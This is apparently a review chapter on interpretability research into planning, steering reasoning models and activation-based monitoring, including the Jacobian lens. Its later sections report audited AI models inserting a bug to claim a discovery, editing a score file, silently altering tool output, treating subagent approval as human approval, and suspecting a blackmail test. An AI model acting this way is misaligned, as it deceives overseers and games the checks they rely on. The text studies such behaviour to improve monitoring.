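If a network searches, more time should let it search further. Bush and colleagues made the Sokoban network stand still for five steps at the start of a level, which gave it 15 extra passes through its layers. The routes that the probes read from its activations then predicted more accurately what it later did. Among copies of the network saved early in training, those whose plans were easier to read tended to solve more additional levels when given the extra time.

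This explains a benefit that engineers already had. Guez and colleagues found in 2019 that additional passes improved the network's play, six years before anyone read its plans. The explanation could still help developers, for instance by letting them use the probes to stop the network once its route no longer changes, but Bush and colleagues did not build such a system. They also steered the network towards correct solutions in levels it normally fails, though, as with the nouns, somebody has to know the solution first.

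### Reading an intended action in advance

The same probes also have a safety use. Someone overseeing the Sokoban network could use them to see its planned route for a box several moves ahead, and could change that route by altering the activations. This works even though the network produces no written reasoning. If overseers could do this with a language model that operates a computer, they could stop a harmful action before it began.

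In Sokoban, though, the researchers could list in advance everything a plan might contain. Each square has one of five labels for the player and one of five for boxes. The researchers could take the correct labels automatically from the network's later moves, and they collected 3,000 games of training data this way. An agent that works on a company's software can act in countless ways, and nobody has a comparable list of its possible intentions. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in one other game, a small version of PacMan, but left open whether a general-purpose agent in a general environment would learn to plan.

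Rhymes are also an unusually easy case for a monitor. The first line shows which sound the second must end on, so an overseer learns little more from a probe that detects the sound than from the text itself. When Ma and Rui trained probes on ordinary text, the probes became steadily less accurate the further ahead they predicted. At eight tokens ahead, they did about as well as a baseline that used only how common each token was. Detecting a harmful intention that the text doesn't reveal would be more like predicting ordinary text than like predicting a rhyme.

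A probe for one kind of plan may also fail to detect another. Maar and colleagues report that the attention heads that carry rhymes in Gemma2 9B contribute little when the model prepares the answer to a question. Hanna and Ameisen found separate mechanisms for choosing articles and writing couplets, and they expect models to acquire planning piece by piece, starting with the tasks that matter most in training. If so, an overseer would need to know which kinds of plan to look for.

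Even an accurate forecast may not show an overseer where to intervene. In Llama-3.1-70B, a probe at the line break can help forecast the rhyme, but changing the activation there has almost no effect on the rhyme. An overseer who predicted a dangerous action could likewise intervene in the wrong place.

Hanna and Ameisen connect their work to scheming, in which a model secretly works towards a goal of its own. They found little complex planning in Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. This is mildly reassuring about those models, but much larger ones remain untested. To look for hidden goals, they propose starting from a broad action, such as a refusal or a suspicious suggestion, and tracing which features caused it. This requires a direction in the activations that represents the action as a whole, and little work has been done on this. It also requires transcoders for large models,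 and few of these transcoders are public.

A plan for a long task also has to last much longer than those in the rhyme experiments, which cover about eight tokens. An agent may produce many thousands of tokens while reading new results and changing course. A transformer could keep such a plan by writing it down, or by working it out again from the earlier text whenever it needs it. If the model keeps reconstructing the plan, a probe at a single position might detect only the next small step. The experiments on rhymes and puzzles don't show how often that would happen.

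## Self-correction and steering for accuracy

An agent that carries out a long plan also has to detect when a step has gone wrong. Reasoning models revise their work often and visibly, so researchers can mark where this happens and look for causes in the activations. They have found directions that make a model backtrack more or less. Developers hope to use these directions to get more right answers, but so far changing how long a model reasons has proved much easier than changing how often it is right.

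### Making a steering vector for backtracking

In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) studied distilled versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which are smaller models trained to imitate its written reasoning. They collected the distilled models' reasoning on 500 tasks, from mathematical logic to lateral thinking, and had GPT-4o label each passage by its function, such as backtracking, expressing uncertainty or testing an example.

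To compute the backtracking vector, the researchers averaged the activations at one layer over every passage labelled as backtracking, starting from the token just before it, and subtracted the average over all the reasoning. That preceding token matters because it is where the model either continues or turns back. They rescaled the vector to the typical size of an activation. To choose the layer, they estimated how much adding the vector at each layer would change the model's next token, and ignored the early layers, where the vectors mostly encode particular words. For backtracking in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they chose layer 12.

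On 50 new tasks, adding the vector while the model wrote increased the share of the text that was backtracking, and subtracting the vector reduced it. Vectors for uncertainty and example testing worked the same way. These results measure how often a behaviour occurs, so they don't show whether a model that writes "Wait" twice as often is catching more errors or only taking longer to reach the same answer.

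### A direction the base model already has

A base model has only learned to predict text, before any training in reasoning. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked whether the backtracking direction already exists in a base model. They ran the same reasoning text through Llama-3.1-8B and its distilled version, and computed one vector from each model's activations.

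Steering vectors computed from activations about 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually at the start of the previous sentence, worked better than vectors computed from the backtracking itself. Something that leads to backtracking is therefore present before the model writes "Wait".

The vectors from the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Steering with either one made the distilled model write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, but neither made the base model backtrack. Ward and colleagues conclude that the base model already represents something that reasoning training later connects to backtracking. They don't know what it is, but it isn't simply the word "wait", because the base model's vector does not directly raise that word's probability at the output.

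Vectors from other kinds of passages, such as deduction, had much less effect. But random noise also made the model write "Wait" noticeably more often, so a small part of any vector's effect may come simply from disturbing the model.

The direction also made a poor probe. It was active through most of the text, including many places without backtracking, and inactive at some places where the model did backtrack. It is therefore more useful for steering than for monitoring. Ward and colleagues suspect that it is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking. They studied only one pair of models.

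### Confidence and the decision to stop

*On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) measures how steering affects models' answers. It tests three 32-billion-parameter models (Olmo 3, Qwen 3 and a distilled DeepSeek-R1) on five sets of questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. It examines answer proposals, the sentences in which a model states an answer and could plausibly stop. In about 87% of attempts, the model proposed only one distinct answer but typically proposed it five to nine times.

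To find a direction for confidence, the researchers interrupted the model after each proposal and added the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is". They computed the model's average rating from the probabilities it gave to the ten digits. Then they subtracted the mean activation for 100 low-confidence proposals from the mean for 100 high-confidence ones. For comparison, they built a commitment direction from the difference between final proposals and earlier ones.

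The confidence and commitment directions controlled backtracking about equally well. In Qwen 3, subtracting the confidence direction right after a proposal raised the probability of a word such as "Wait" or "But" by 42 percentage points, and adding it lowered the probability by 22. But the commitment direction had little effect on the model's stated confidence, and the two directions were almost perpendicular, so the confidence direction captures more than a tendency to write "Wait".

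The researchers next steered every token the model wrote after a proposal in the middle of its reasoning. Adding confidence shortened the remaining text by 1,323 tokens on average and led to about four fewer further proposals. Subtracting it lengthened the text by 2,511 tokens and added almost five proposals.

Steering confidence hardly changed accuracy. At the chosen strengths, adding confidence lowered accuracy by 0 to 0.6 percentage points, and subtracting it changed accuracy by between −1.2 and +0.2 points. Rerunning the models without steering produced changes about as large, from −1.1 to +0.8. Cheng and colleagues favoured strengths that left accuracy almost unchanged, which partly explains the lack of harm. It doesn't explain the lack of benefit, because the largest gain from steering at any strength they tried, across both directions and all three models, was 0.4 points. Stronger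 steering could do serious damage. In Qwen 3, doubling the strength at which they subtracted confidence lowered accuracy by 41 points.

The total is near zero because two small effects nearly cancel out. Cheng and colleagues selected wrong proposals for questions the model had answered correctly at another point, and correct proposals for questions it had also answered wrongly. The table shows how often the model then corrected the wrong proposals and how often it replaced the correct ones with wrong answers.

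| Model | Corrected, less confident | Corrected, no steering | Corrected, more confident | Lost, less confident | Lost, no steering | Lost, more confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 18% | 16% | 11% | 9% | 7% | 4% |
| Qwen 3 | 18% | 16% | 15% | 13% | 12% | 12% |
| Distilled R1 | 19% | 17% | 14% | 13% | 9% | 6% |

A less confident model corrected slightly more wrong answers but also changed slightly more right answers to wrong ones. Each figure is based on 40 to 68 proposals, so the individual differences are uncertain, but the pattern makes sense because lower confidence makes a model reconsider its answers whether they are right or wrong. Most attempts contain only one distinct answer, so reconsidering it usually leads to the same answer again.

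Shorter reasoning is still useful because it uses less compute. A developer can't know in advance where a model will propose answers, so Cheng and colleagues also steered the models slightly toward confidence from the first token. This shortened responses by 15% in Olmo 3, 8% in Qwen 3 and 20% in the distilled model. Average accuracy fell by 2.3, 0.4 and 1.2 points, respectively, though only the loss in Olmo 3 was clearly larger than chance would explain. Early confidence probably does harm when it stops a model from reconsidering its first approach to a hard problem. Waiting 5,000 tokens before steering avoided most of the accuracy loss but gave up about half of the reduction in length. The researchers call this a proof of concept, not a practical method.

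They also compared steering with inserting a sentence in the middle of the reasoning, such as "Therefore, my final answer is" followed by the answer. In all three models, the inserted sentence ended the reasoning soon afterwards more often than steering a single token did. Steering was better at making a model reconsider an answer it was about to settle on. A developer who only wants shorter reasoning could therefore first try inserting a sentence, which requires no access to activations.

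### Why models miss their own errors

In those experiments, the unsteered models fixed only about one in six of the wrong answers they were able to fix. Revising an answer helps only if the model can tell that the answer is wrong. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier evidence that language models can often fix a mistake once someone points it out, but struggle to find it themselves. The paper examines the internals of four small models, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, to find out why.

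The test used word problems with a single easy sum. Faulty solutions either miscalculated the sum, as in "5 + 8 = 16", or got it right but stated the wrong final answer, as in "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." Each faulty solution was paired with its correct counterpart, and the model had to classify each solution as valid or invalid. The general-purpose Qwen model judged only about 60% of pairs correctly, while a version of it trained for mathematics scored about 99%.

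Bertolazzi and colleagues used a fast approximation of activation patching to find the connections responsible for these judgements. Fewer than 0.1% of a model's connections were enough to reproduce its behaviour. The most important components were attention heads in the lower and middle layers, which they call consistency heads. These heads compare the numbers in the solution with one another, so they detect the mismatch if the sum gives 13 and the final sentence gives 16.

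This check compares numbers without verifying the arithmetic. If a solution contains "5 + 8 = 16" and then uses 16 as Jane's number of apples, the check misses the error because the two numbers match. The models do compute the correct sum, but mostly in higher layers, after the middle layers have already made the comparison. As with two-hop questions, the model has the information it needs, but the relevant layers can't access it.

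The repair also resembles back-patching. When Bertolazzi and colleagues added activations from higher layers to lower ones, the models became significantly better at detecting errors, enough, they report, to close the gap. Unlike the vectors for backtracking and confidence, this intervention gives the model the information it was missing, so it is a more promising way to improve self-correction. A model that detects errors better could also check another model's work as well as its own.

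It is unclear how much this matters for current reasoning models, because the four models had to judge a solution without writing out any work of their own. A reasoning model can redo the sum in its chain of thought, which returns the result to the lower layers as text. The gap may be one reason that writing "Let me check" helps when the model then redoes the calculation. The gap would not explain errors where the arithmetic is right but the model has misunderstood the question.

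### Steering a base model into reasoning

The strongest evidence that steering can raise accuracy comes from *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025), which compared nine reasoning models with their base models. Four of the nine had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own successful attempts. Four were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and one, QwQ-32B, was trained with a mixture of both.

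Venhoff and colleagues wanted to know whether this training gives a base model the individual operations of reasoning, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal, or teaches it when to use operations it already has. In the second case, it should be possible to make the base model reason well by controlling from outside when it uses each operation.

They first sorted each reasoning model's sentences into categories by training a sparse autoencoder, which finds features in activations much as the transcoder in the rhyme study does. Sparse autoencoders often have many thousands of features, but these had only 5 to 15, so each feature had to represent a broad kind of reasoning step. A language model then named the categories. For one reasoning model, people also labelled the categories themselves, and they agreed with 14 of the 15 names.

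The researchers then trained one steering vector for each category in the base model, rather than computing the vectors by subtracting averages. They ran the reasoning model's text through the base model and found the positions where the two models predicted different next tokens. They trained the vectors, along with a small network that sets the steering strength, to move the base model towards the reasoning model's prediction at those positions.

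The finished system, which they call a hybrid, writes text one token at a time:

1. The base model and the reasoning model each predict the next token.
2. If they agree, the system writes that token.
3. If they disagree, the autoencoder reads the reasoning model's activation and selects the most active category, such as checking a result.
4. The system adds the vector for that category to the base model's activation, and the base model chooses the token.

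To score the hybrid, Venhoff and colleagues calculated how much of the accuracy gap between the two original models it closed:

share recovered = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base).

The table gives results on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH500, a harder set of competition-style problems.

| Reasoning model and its training | Test | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Share recovered |
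|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, reinforcement learning | GSM8K | 51.9% | 68.1% | 74.7% | 71% |
| 1.5B, reinforcement learning | MATH500 | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| 7B, reinforcement learning | GSM8K | 71.5% | 90.7% | 93.4% | 88% |
| 7B, reinforcement learning | MATH500 | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% |
| 32B, reinforcement learning | GSM8K | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% | 94% |
| 32B, reinforcement learning | MATH500 | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
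| 32B, distilled | GSM8K | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% | 32% |
| 32B, distilled | MATH500 | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |

Across three mathematics tests, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap for the models trained with reinforcement learning while steering only about 5% to 12% of tokens. For the other models, the paper reports an average recovery of 11%, which fits its results only if QwQ-32B counts as distilled. The four purely distilled models average 8.5%, and the two smallest gained almost nothing.

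The 76% also depends heavily on small models and easy problems. On the two harder tests, the hybrids based on 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter models recovered about half of the gap. That is still a gain of 11 to 21 percentage points, far more than confidence steering achieved.

### What the reasoning model contributes

The hybrid needs a complete reasoning model to process every token and determine when to steer and in which direction, so anyone who can run the hybrid can also run the reasoning model alone. Doing so would take less computation and, in 11 of the 12 comparisons for models trained with reinforcement learning, give more accurate answers. In the other comparison, the smallest hybrid scored 0.7 points higher.

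Venhoff and colleagues tested which parts of the system matter by randomizing them one at a time, in one small and one large pair of models. The complete system recovered about 77% of the gap in both. When they steered at the right moments but chose the category at random, recovery fell to 20–28%. Replacing the trained vectors with random ones made the hybrid worse than the base model. Steering at random positions also made the small hybrid worse than its base model, while the large one still recovered 28%.

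The vectors, the choice of category and the timing all contribute. The reasoning model supplies the category and the timing, and the researchers also trained the vectors on text from that model.

This complicates the claim that the base model can already reason. Venhoff and colleagues argue that a handful of vectors, applied occasionally, can't contain the answers to the problems. That is convincing for the vectors alone, but the reasoning model also guides the base model on each problem. Suppose the base model is about to write that 7 × 8 is 54, and the reasoning model would write 56. The hybrid steers the base model at exactly that token, where its first choice is probably wrong. The random-category test limits how much this timing alone can explain, since steering at the right moment with an ill-chosen vector recovered only about a quarter of the gap.

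The difference between the two kinds of training makes the interpretation more plausible. Reinforcement learning reinforces things the model already does some of the time, whereas distillation can teach it steps from its teacher that it would never take on its own. If so, steering should work better for models trained with reinforcement learning, and it did. But Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the weak results for distilled models might come from how they trained the vectors.

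Ward and colleagues' experiment on one of these distilled pairs, Llama-3.1-8B and its DeepSeek version, supports the same reading. They found that the direction for backtracking existed in the base model but did not cause backtracking there. For the same pair, the hybrid scored about the same as the base model or slightly worse. A base model can contain a representation that its reasoning version uses but lack the machinery to act on it, so it is too strong to say that such a model "knows how to reason".

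### Drawing out an ability and adding one

All the gains here come from drawing out abilities the model already has but doesn't use reliably. Steering hasn't added an ability, in the sense of letting a model solve problems that neither it nor any comparable model could solve before. The hybrid closes part of the gap to an existing model, and the method is unlikely to take it much further, because the vectors and the timing both come from imitating that model.

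Gains of the first kind can still be important. If people could cheaply draw out reasoning from a base model, they could skip expensive training, and safety tests of the base model would underestimate what users could get from it. The system would need to choose when to intervene without a reasoning model's help, perhaps by using a small classifier that reads the base model's activations. Venhoff and colleagues mention another group's method that uses lightweight probes for this, but they don't test such probes in their hybrid. They also test only mathematics, and they warn that their categories are biased towards it.

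Saving tokens is different from both. Cheng and colleagues got models to reach much the same answers in less text. This is a capability gain too, but it adds little if ordinary methods shorten reasoning equally well, and the effect of the inserted sentence suggests that they might.

### Comparison with ordinary methods

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) made the best-known comparison of steering with its ordinary alternatives in *AxBench*. They tried to make two versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, include a given concept in their answers. For example, if the concept is the Golden Gate Bridge and the user asks for help with an email, a well-steered model should write a useful email that mentions the bridge.

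A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the request and how fluent it was. Wu and colleagues combined the three ratings with a harmonic mean, which gives low ratings extra weight. An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, and an answer with a single 0 gets 0. A vector so strong that it makes a model write incoherently about bridges therefore scores badly.

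Prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Features from sparse autoencoders were not competitive and did worse than a simple difference of average activations. The only activation-based method that came close to prompting and fine-tuning was ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues developed themselves. It resembles fine-tuning in that it learns its direction from labelled examples.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly dispute this result. They found that sparse autoencoders could come close to low-rank fine-tuning on AxBench if researchers used labelled examples to choose and name the features. Much of the earlier failure may therefore have come from picking the wrong features. But the method then needs supervision, so it loses one of its advantages over fine-tuning.

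AxBench measures how well a method controls what a model writes about, which may not predict how well it controls whether the model reasons correctly. It is easy to prompt a model to mention a bridge, but telling it to "notice your mistakes" may do nothing if it can't detect them. For example, the repair for missed arithmetic errors moves information between layers, which is hard to imitate with an instruction.

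The reasoning experiments include few of the comparisons that would settle this. Venhoff and colleagues gave the base model and the hybrid the same prompt, which isolates the effect of steering but doesn't show how much a better prompt or a few worked examples would have helped the base model. They do mention a strong competitor from fine-tuning, a separate study in which Ward and others trained rank-1 adapters, which change each weight matrix by the product of just two vectors. These recovered 73% to 90% of a reasoning model's performance, which is at least in the same range as the hybrid's average, although the experiments were different. The adapted model also runs on its own.

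In these comparisons, the models trained with reinforcement learning performed best, and the hybrids only partly matched them. The signals that steer the hybrids also came from that training. A developer would therefore have to finish the training before building a hybrid, and would already have the better model.

### From the laboratory to deployed models

None of these studies describes a developer using steering to raise the reasoning accuracy of a deployed model. Companies don't have to disclose how they run their models, so some may be doing it privately. But the published results suggest they have little reason to use steering this way, because a model trained to reason doesn't need a steering vector to do so, and the vectors tested on such models barely changed their accuracy.

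Interest in such uses is still growing. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) draw on more than 200 papers in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a guide to applying mechanistic interpretability, which could improve reasoning and other capabilities. They argue that making models larger is running into limits and that further progress will require changing them from the inside. Gains from work with that aim would be intended, so they would not count as spillover.

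The two papers by Venhoff and colleagues and the one by Ward and colleagues fit the definition of spillover more closely, because their main aim was to understand what reasoning models learn. MATS, a training programme for AI alignment researchers, supported the later Venhoff paper and the Ward paper. The later Venhoff paper says its findings could help people develop reasoning models more efficiently. If reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use operations it already has, developers might get the same result with fewer examples or by training far fewer parameters.

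That could matter more than any steering vector, because it would change how developers train models. But the idea did not depend on interpretability. Venhoff and colleagues cite earlier work which found that reinforcement learning mostly amplifies patterns from pretraining, and another study in which a single well-chosen example greatly improved reasoning. Their experiment gives a more detailed account of what gets amplified, but no developer has yet reported changing its training because of it.

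## What monitoring gains from knowing the mechanism

Steering a model's confidence barely changed how often it was right, but a signal that is no use for steering may still be useful for monitoring. An activation monitor adds to a monitor that reads the chain of thought only if it detects something the written reasoning doesn't show. It must also do so early enough to act on, for example before an agent deletes the backups, and raise few enough false alarms for people to check them.

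### Why rare behaviour produces false alarms

The last condition is hard to meet because the behaviour that overseers most want to catch is usually rare. Suppose a company's agents carry out 100,000 tasks a day and sabotage 10 of them, and a monitor catches 90% of the sabotage but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless tasks. The monitor would raise 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 1 alarm in 100 would be real. At ten minutes per alarm, checking them all would take about 168 hours every day.

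In general, the share of alarms that are true is

p·c / (p·c + (1 − p)·f),

where p is the share of tasks that are harmful, c is the share of harmful tasks that the monitor catches, and f is the share of harmless tasks that it flags. When p is tiny, almost everything depends on f. In the example, raising c from 90% to 100% adds one true alarm. Lowering f from 1% to 0.01% leaves only about 10 false alarms, so nearly half of all alarms are real.

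Overseers can lower f by raising the monitor's alarm threshold, but then they miss more sabotage. They can also run a low-compute probe on every task and a slower check only on the tasks the probe flags. If the second check wrongly flags 1% of the harmless tasks it receives, about 10 false alarms remain. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. A harmless crime story, for example, might trigger both.

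Establishing a low false-alarm rate also takes a lot of data. A monitor that raises no false alarms on 300 harmless tasks could still raise them on 1% of such tasks in the long run.

### A probe for correct answers

Wrong answers are an easier target than sabotage because they are far more common. Zhang and colleagues tested their probe for correct intermediate answers on six open reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They trained a separate probe for each pairing of model and problem set, using four sets: school-level word problems (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH), competition mathematics (AIME) and multiple-choice logic questions (KnowLogic).

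They measured the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Probe trained on | Tested on GSM8K | Tested on MATH | Tested on AIME | Tested on KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
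| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

The GSM8K and MATH probes worked about equally well on each other's problems, but the GSM8K probe did little better than chance on logic. The AIME figures are imprecise because the test contained only 30 problems.

The scores transferred less well than the rankings. If a probe is well calibrated, about 90% of the answers it scores at 0.9 are right. The probes for this model were off by 3 to 10 percentage points on average on the kind of problem they were trained on, but the three probes in the table were off by 25 to 31 points on AIME. One likely reason is that about 77% of the model's intermediate answers were right on MATH, compared with 35% on AIME. An alarm threshold that suits one kind of task may therefore be badly wrong for another.

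Some of the probe's signal is present before the model reaches an answer. On MATH, the probe's accuracy was 65% a tenth of the way through the reasoning that led to an answer, and 79% at the end. Calling every answer right would score about 77%, so the AUC of 0.84 is better evidence than accuracy that the probe detects a real difference.

To test early stopping, Zhang and colleagues ran the Llama model on MATH and cut off its reasoning at the first intermediate answer that the probe scored above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.85, the model wrote 24% fewer tokens and got 88.2% of the problems right, compared with 88.6% when it finished its reasoning, a difference of two problems out of 500. A threshold of 0.9 saved 19% of the tokens with no loss of accuracy. Stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers was clearly worse, with about 82.5% accuracy compared with the probe's 87.4%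 for the same number of tokens.

The two uses of the probe allow very different error rates. When a developer uses it to save tokens, a mistake produces one wrong answer, and the developer can check on a benchmark whether the savings justify the errors. An overseer who relies on a similar probe to catch rare sabotage needs far fewer false alarms and has few real cases to test it on. A probe can therefore be ready for the capability use long before it is ready for the safety use.

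### Reasoning after the answer is settled

Boppana and colleagues trained probes to predict the answer a model would eventually give, right or wrong. They studied the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, on two multiple-choice tests. MMLU-Redux mostly requires recall, while GPQA-Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions.

At each point in the reasoning, they tried to predict the final answer in three ways: a probe, forced answering, and a text monitor. Forced answering means interrupting the model and making it choose an answer. The text monitor was a second language model that read the reasoning so far and named an answer only if the text indicated one.

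Linear probes on a single token performed near chance. The researchers instead used an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token and combines the activations from all the reasoning so far. On MMLU, this probe and forced answering predicted the final answer with high accuracy from the start, long before the text monitor could. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout. In one of these, on the meaning of "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's prediction stayed the same.

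Boppana and colleagues call such text performative because it reads like a search for an answer the model has already settled on. They measured this by comparing how fast the probe's accuracy and the text monitor's accuracy rose during the reasoning. A score of 0 means that the two rose at the same rate. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on the harder GPQA, so on GPQA the text monitor's accuracy rose almost as fast as the probe's. GPT-OSS scored 0.435 and 0.227, so its text monitor lagged somewhat even on GPQA.

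The word "performative" may suggest more pretence than there is. Checking a first answer still has some value when a model is 90% likely to keep it. The researchers' explanation involves no intent to mislead. They say that training mainly rewards reasoning models for correct final answers, so it does little to encourage brevity or the disclosure of an early conclusion. The text can still give an overseer a false picture of when and why a model decided.

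Backtracking was at least partly genuine. Steps in which DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation were about twice as common in its other MMLU responses as in the consistently confident ones. But the timing of these steps did not consistently match shifts in the probe's prediction. Whether the shift or the words tended to come first varied between settings and with the researchers' choice of window and threshold, so an overseer can't treat each "Wait" as a sign that the model has just revised its answer internally.

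The same probe also saves tokens by allowing the model's reasoning to be stopped early. For DeepSeek-R1, stopping at 95% confidence on MMLU saved 68% of the tokens, and stopping at 80% confidence on GPQA saved 50%. Both kept 97% of the original accuracy. The paper's abstract reports savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA, probably at other thresholds. Two of the researchers began the project in a training programme for AI alignment research, so these savings nearly fit the definition of spillover.

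Forced answering is an important comparison because it needs no access to activations. It revealed the early answers about as well as the probe did, but required a few extra runs of the model. The probe takes less compute to run continuously, but behavioural testing could have revealed the main finding.

### The Jacobian lens

The probes above detect only what researchers have labelled in advance, such as a correct answer or option B. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which needs no labels. It translates an activation into a ranked list of words the model is disposed to output, now or later.

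It starts from a small change to the activation h at layer ℓ and position t. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final activation at that position and at later ones. For small changes, the effect is proportional, and a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian gives the proportions. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this matrix over 1,000 prompts and many pairs of positions:

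J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for all t′ ≥ t.

To read a new activation, they multiply it by J_ℓ and then apply the model's usual final step:

scores = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

Here norm rescales the vector, W_U is the matrix that turns final activations into a score for each token, and softmax makes the scores add up to 1. Derivatives from a single prompt would mostly show how the model uses a concept in that prompt. The average shows which words an activation generally makes the model more likely to write, so a word can rank highly even if the model never writes it.

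For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens lists "spider" in the middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. To check that the model uses this representation, the researchers measured how far the activation pointed in the "spider" and "ant" directions and swapped the two amounts. The answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 such questions, swapping changed the answer as intended in 70% of cases in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

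These representations are a small part of the activation but have a large effect. In a related experiment on 90 questions, the researchers averaged activations to build a vector for the unspoken step, then split it into the part the lens could express and the rest. The first part made up only about 10% to 15% of the vector's variance, but exchanging it changed the answer in 61% of cases, compared with 28% for the rest. The 28% figure fell to 6% when the researchers also stopped the rest from restoring the concept in the lens's format.

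The model doesn't use the format for everything. After Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, researchers replaced its representation of "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name an author who wrote in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that removing the most active of these representations left fluency and simple recall mostly intact but reduced multi-step reasoning to almost nothing.

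Gurnee and colleagues compare the representations to a global workspace, which in one neuroscientific theory makes a few items available to many brain processes at once, but they take no position on whether models have experiences. Monitoring benefits because some latent reasoning takes place in a format that an overseer can read as words. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens listed 21, 42 and 49 at successively higher layers.

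### Readings from audits of released models

Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to scenarios from Anthropic's audits of its own models. One of these scenarios appears in the Opus 4.5 system card, Anthropic's report on its pre-release tests. An auditor gave the model invented search results claiming that Anthropic had shut down its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported other research news, which was also invented. An auditor couldn't tell from its behaviour alone whether it had hidden bad news about its developer or distrusted the source. The lens listed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" at the search results, which suggests that the model took them for an attempt to manipulate it.

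Four more scenarios come from the audit of Opus 4.6 before its release. In one, the model failed to find a bug in some code, so it inserted one and prepared to present it as a discovery. The lens listed "panic" at the point where the model changed course, and "fake" at the word "add", before the model's own text mentioned deception. In another, the model had to improve a system's performance score and instead edited the file that contained the score. The lens listed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values. In the third, the model replaced a tool's wrong output with the correct value without saying so. In the fourth, it had a subagent approve an action, then treated that as human approval.

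In these four cases, the transcript already contained the misconduct. A reader could see the edit by comparing the score file before and after, and the replacement by reading the tool's output. The lens added evidence about what the model represented at the time, and sometimes gave an earlier warning. These are also selected examples, so they don't show how often the same words appear when a model behaves honestly.

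In a blackmail test, Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. The lens listed "leverage", "blackmail" and "survival" as the model read the emails, and "threatening" and "murder" just before its reply. Yet the model didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. The emails would suggest blackmail to any attentive reader, even one who would never do it, so an alarm triggered by these words would have been false.

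The same test also revealed most clearly something that ordinary testing had missed, which is that the model had earlier made no blackmail attempts partly because it suspected a test. The lens listed "fake" and "fictional" early in the emails, which suggests that the model recognised the situation as staged. A text monitor would usually have noticed this too, because in 71% of runs the model wrote that it was being tested. But the researchers could also remove the recognition by deleting the directions for 28 words and word fragments, such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation". The model then mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. Deleting so many directions may have disturbed the model in other ways, but it still refused in the large majority of runs.

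Gurnee and colleagues also examined models that Anthropic had trained to misbehave, and compared each with a normal version. One had learned to cheat on coding tasks. On 40 ordinary coding requests, the lens often listed words such as "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of this model's response, but almost never did so for the normal model. Another model had a hidden aim of pleasing the systems that scored its training. For this model, the lens listed "reward" and "bias" even on neutral questions. Neither word appeared for the normal model, and the simpler logit lens, which applies W_U without J_ℓ, missed both.

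In the coding result, much of the signal was already present after the model had trained on documents describing how to cheat, before it learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. Words like "fraud" may therefore show that a model associates coding with cheating rather than that it intends to cheat now. Forty requests are also far too few to show that the false-alarm rate is low enough for large-scale monitoring.

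Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the lens could be highly useful for flagging transcripts for review, since it needs only one matrix multiplication per layer, but they don't claim that it is sufficient. Well-practised misconduct might bypass these representations, as the Spanish continuation did. The lens can show only single-token concepts, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. Some of its lists also make no sense to human readers.

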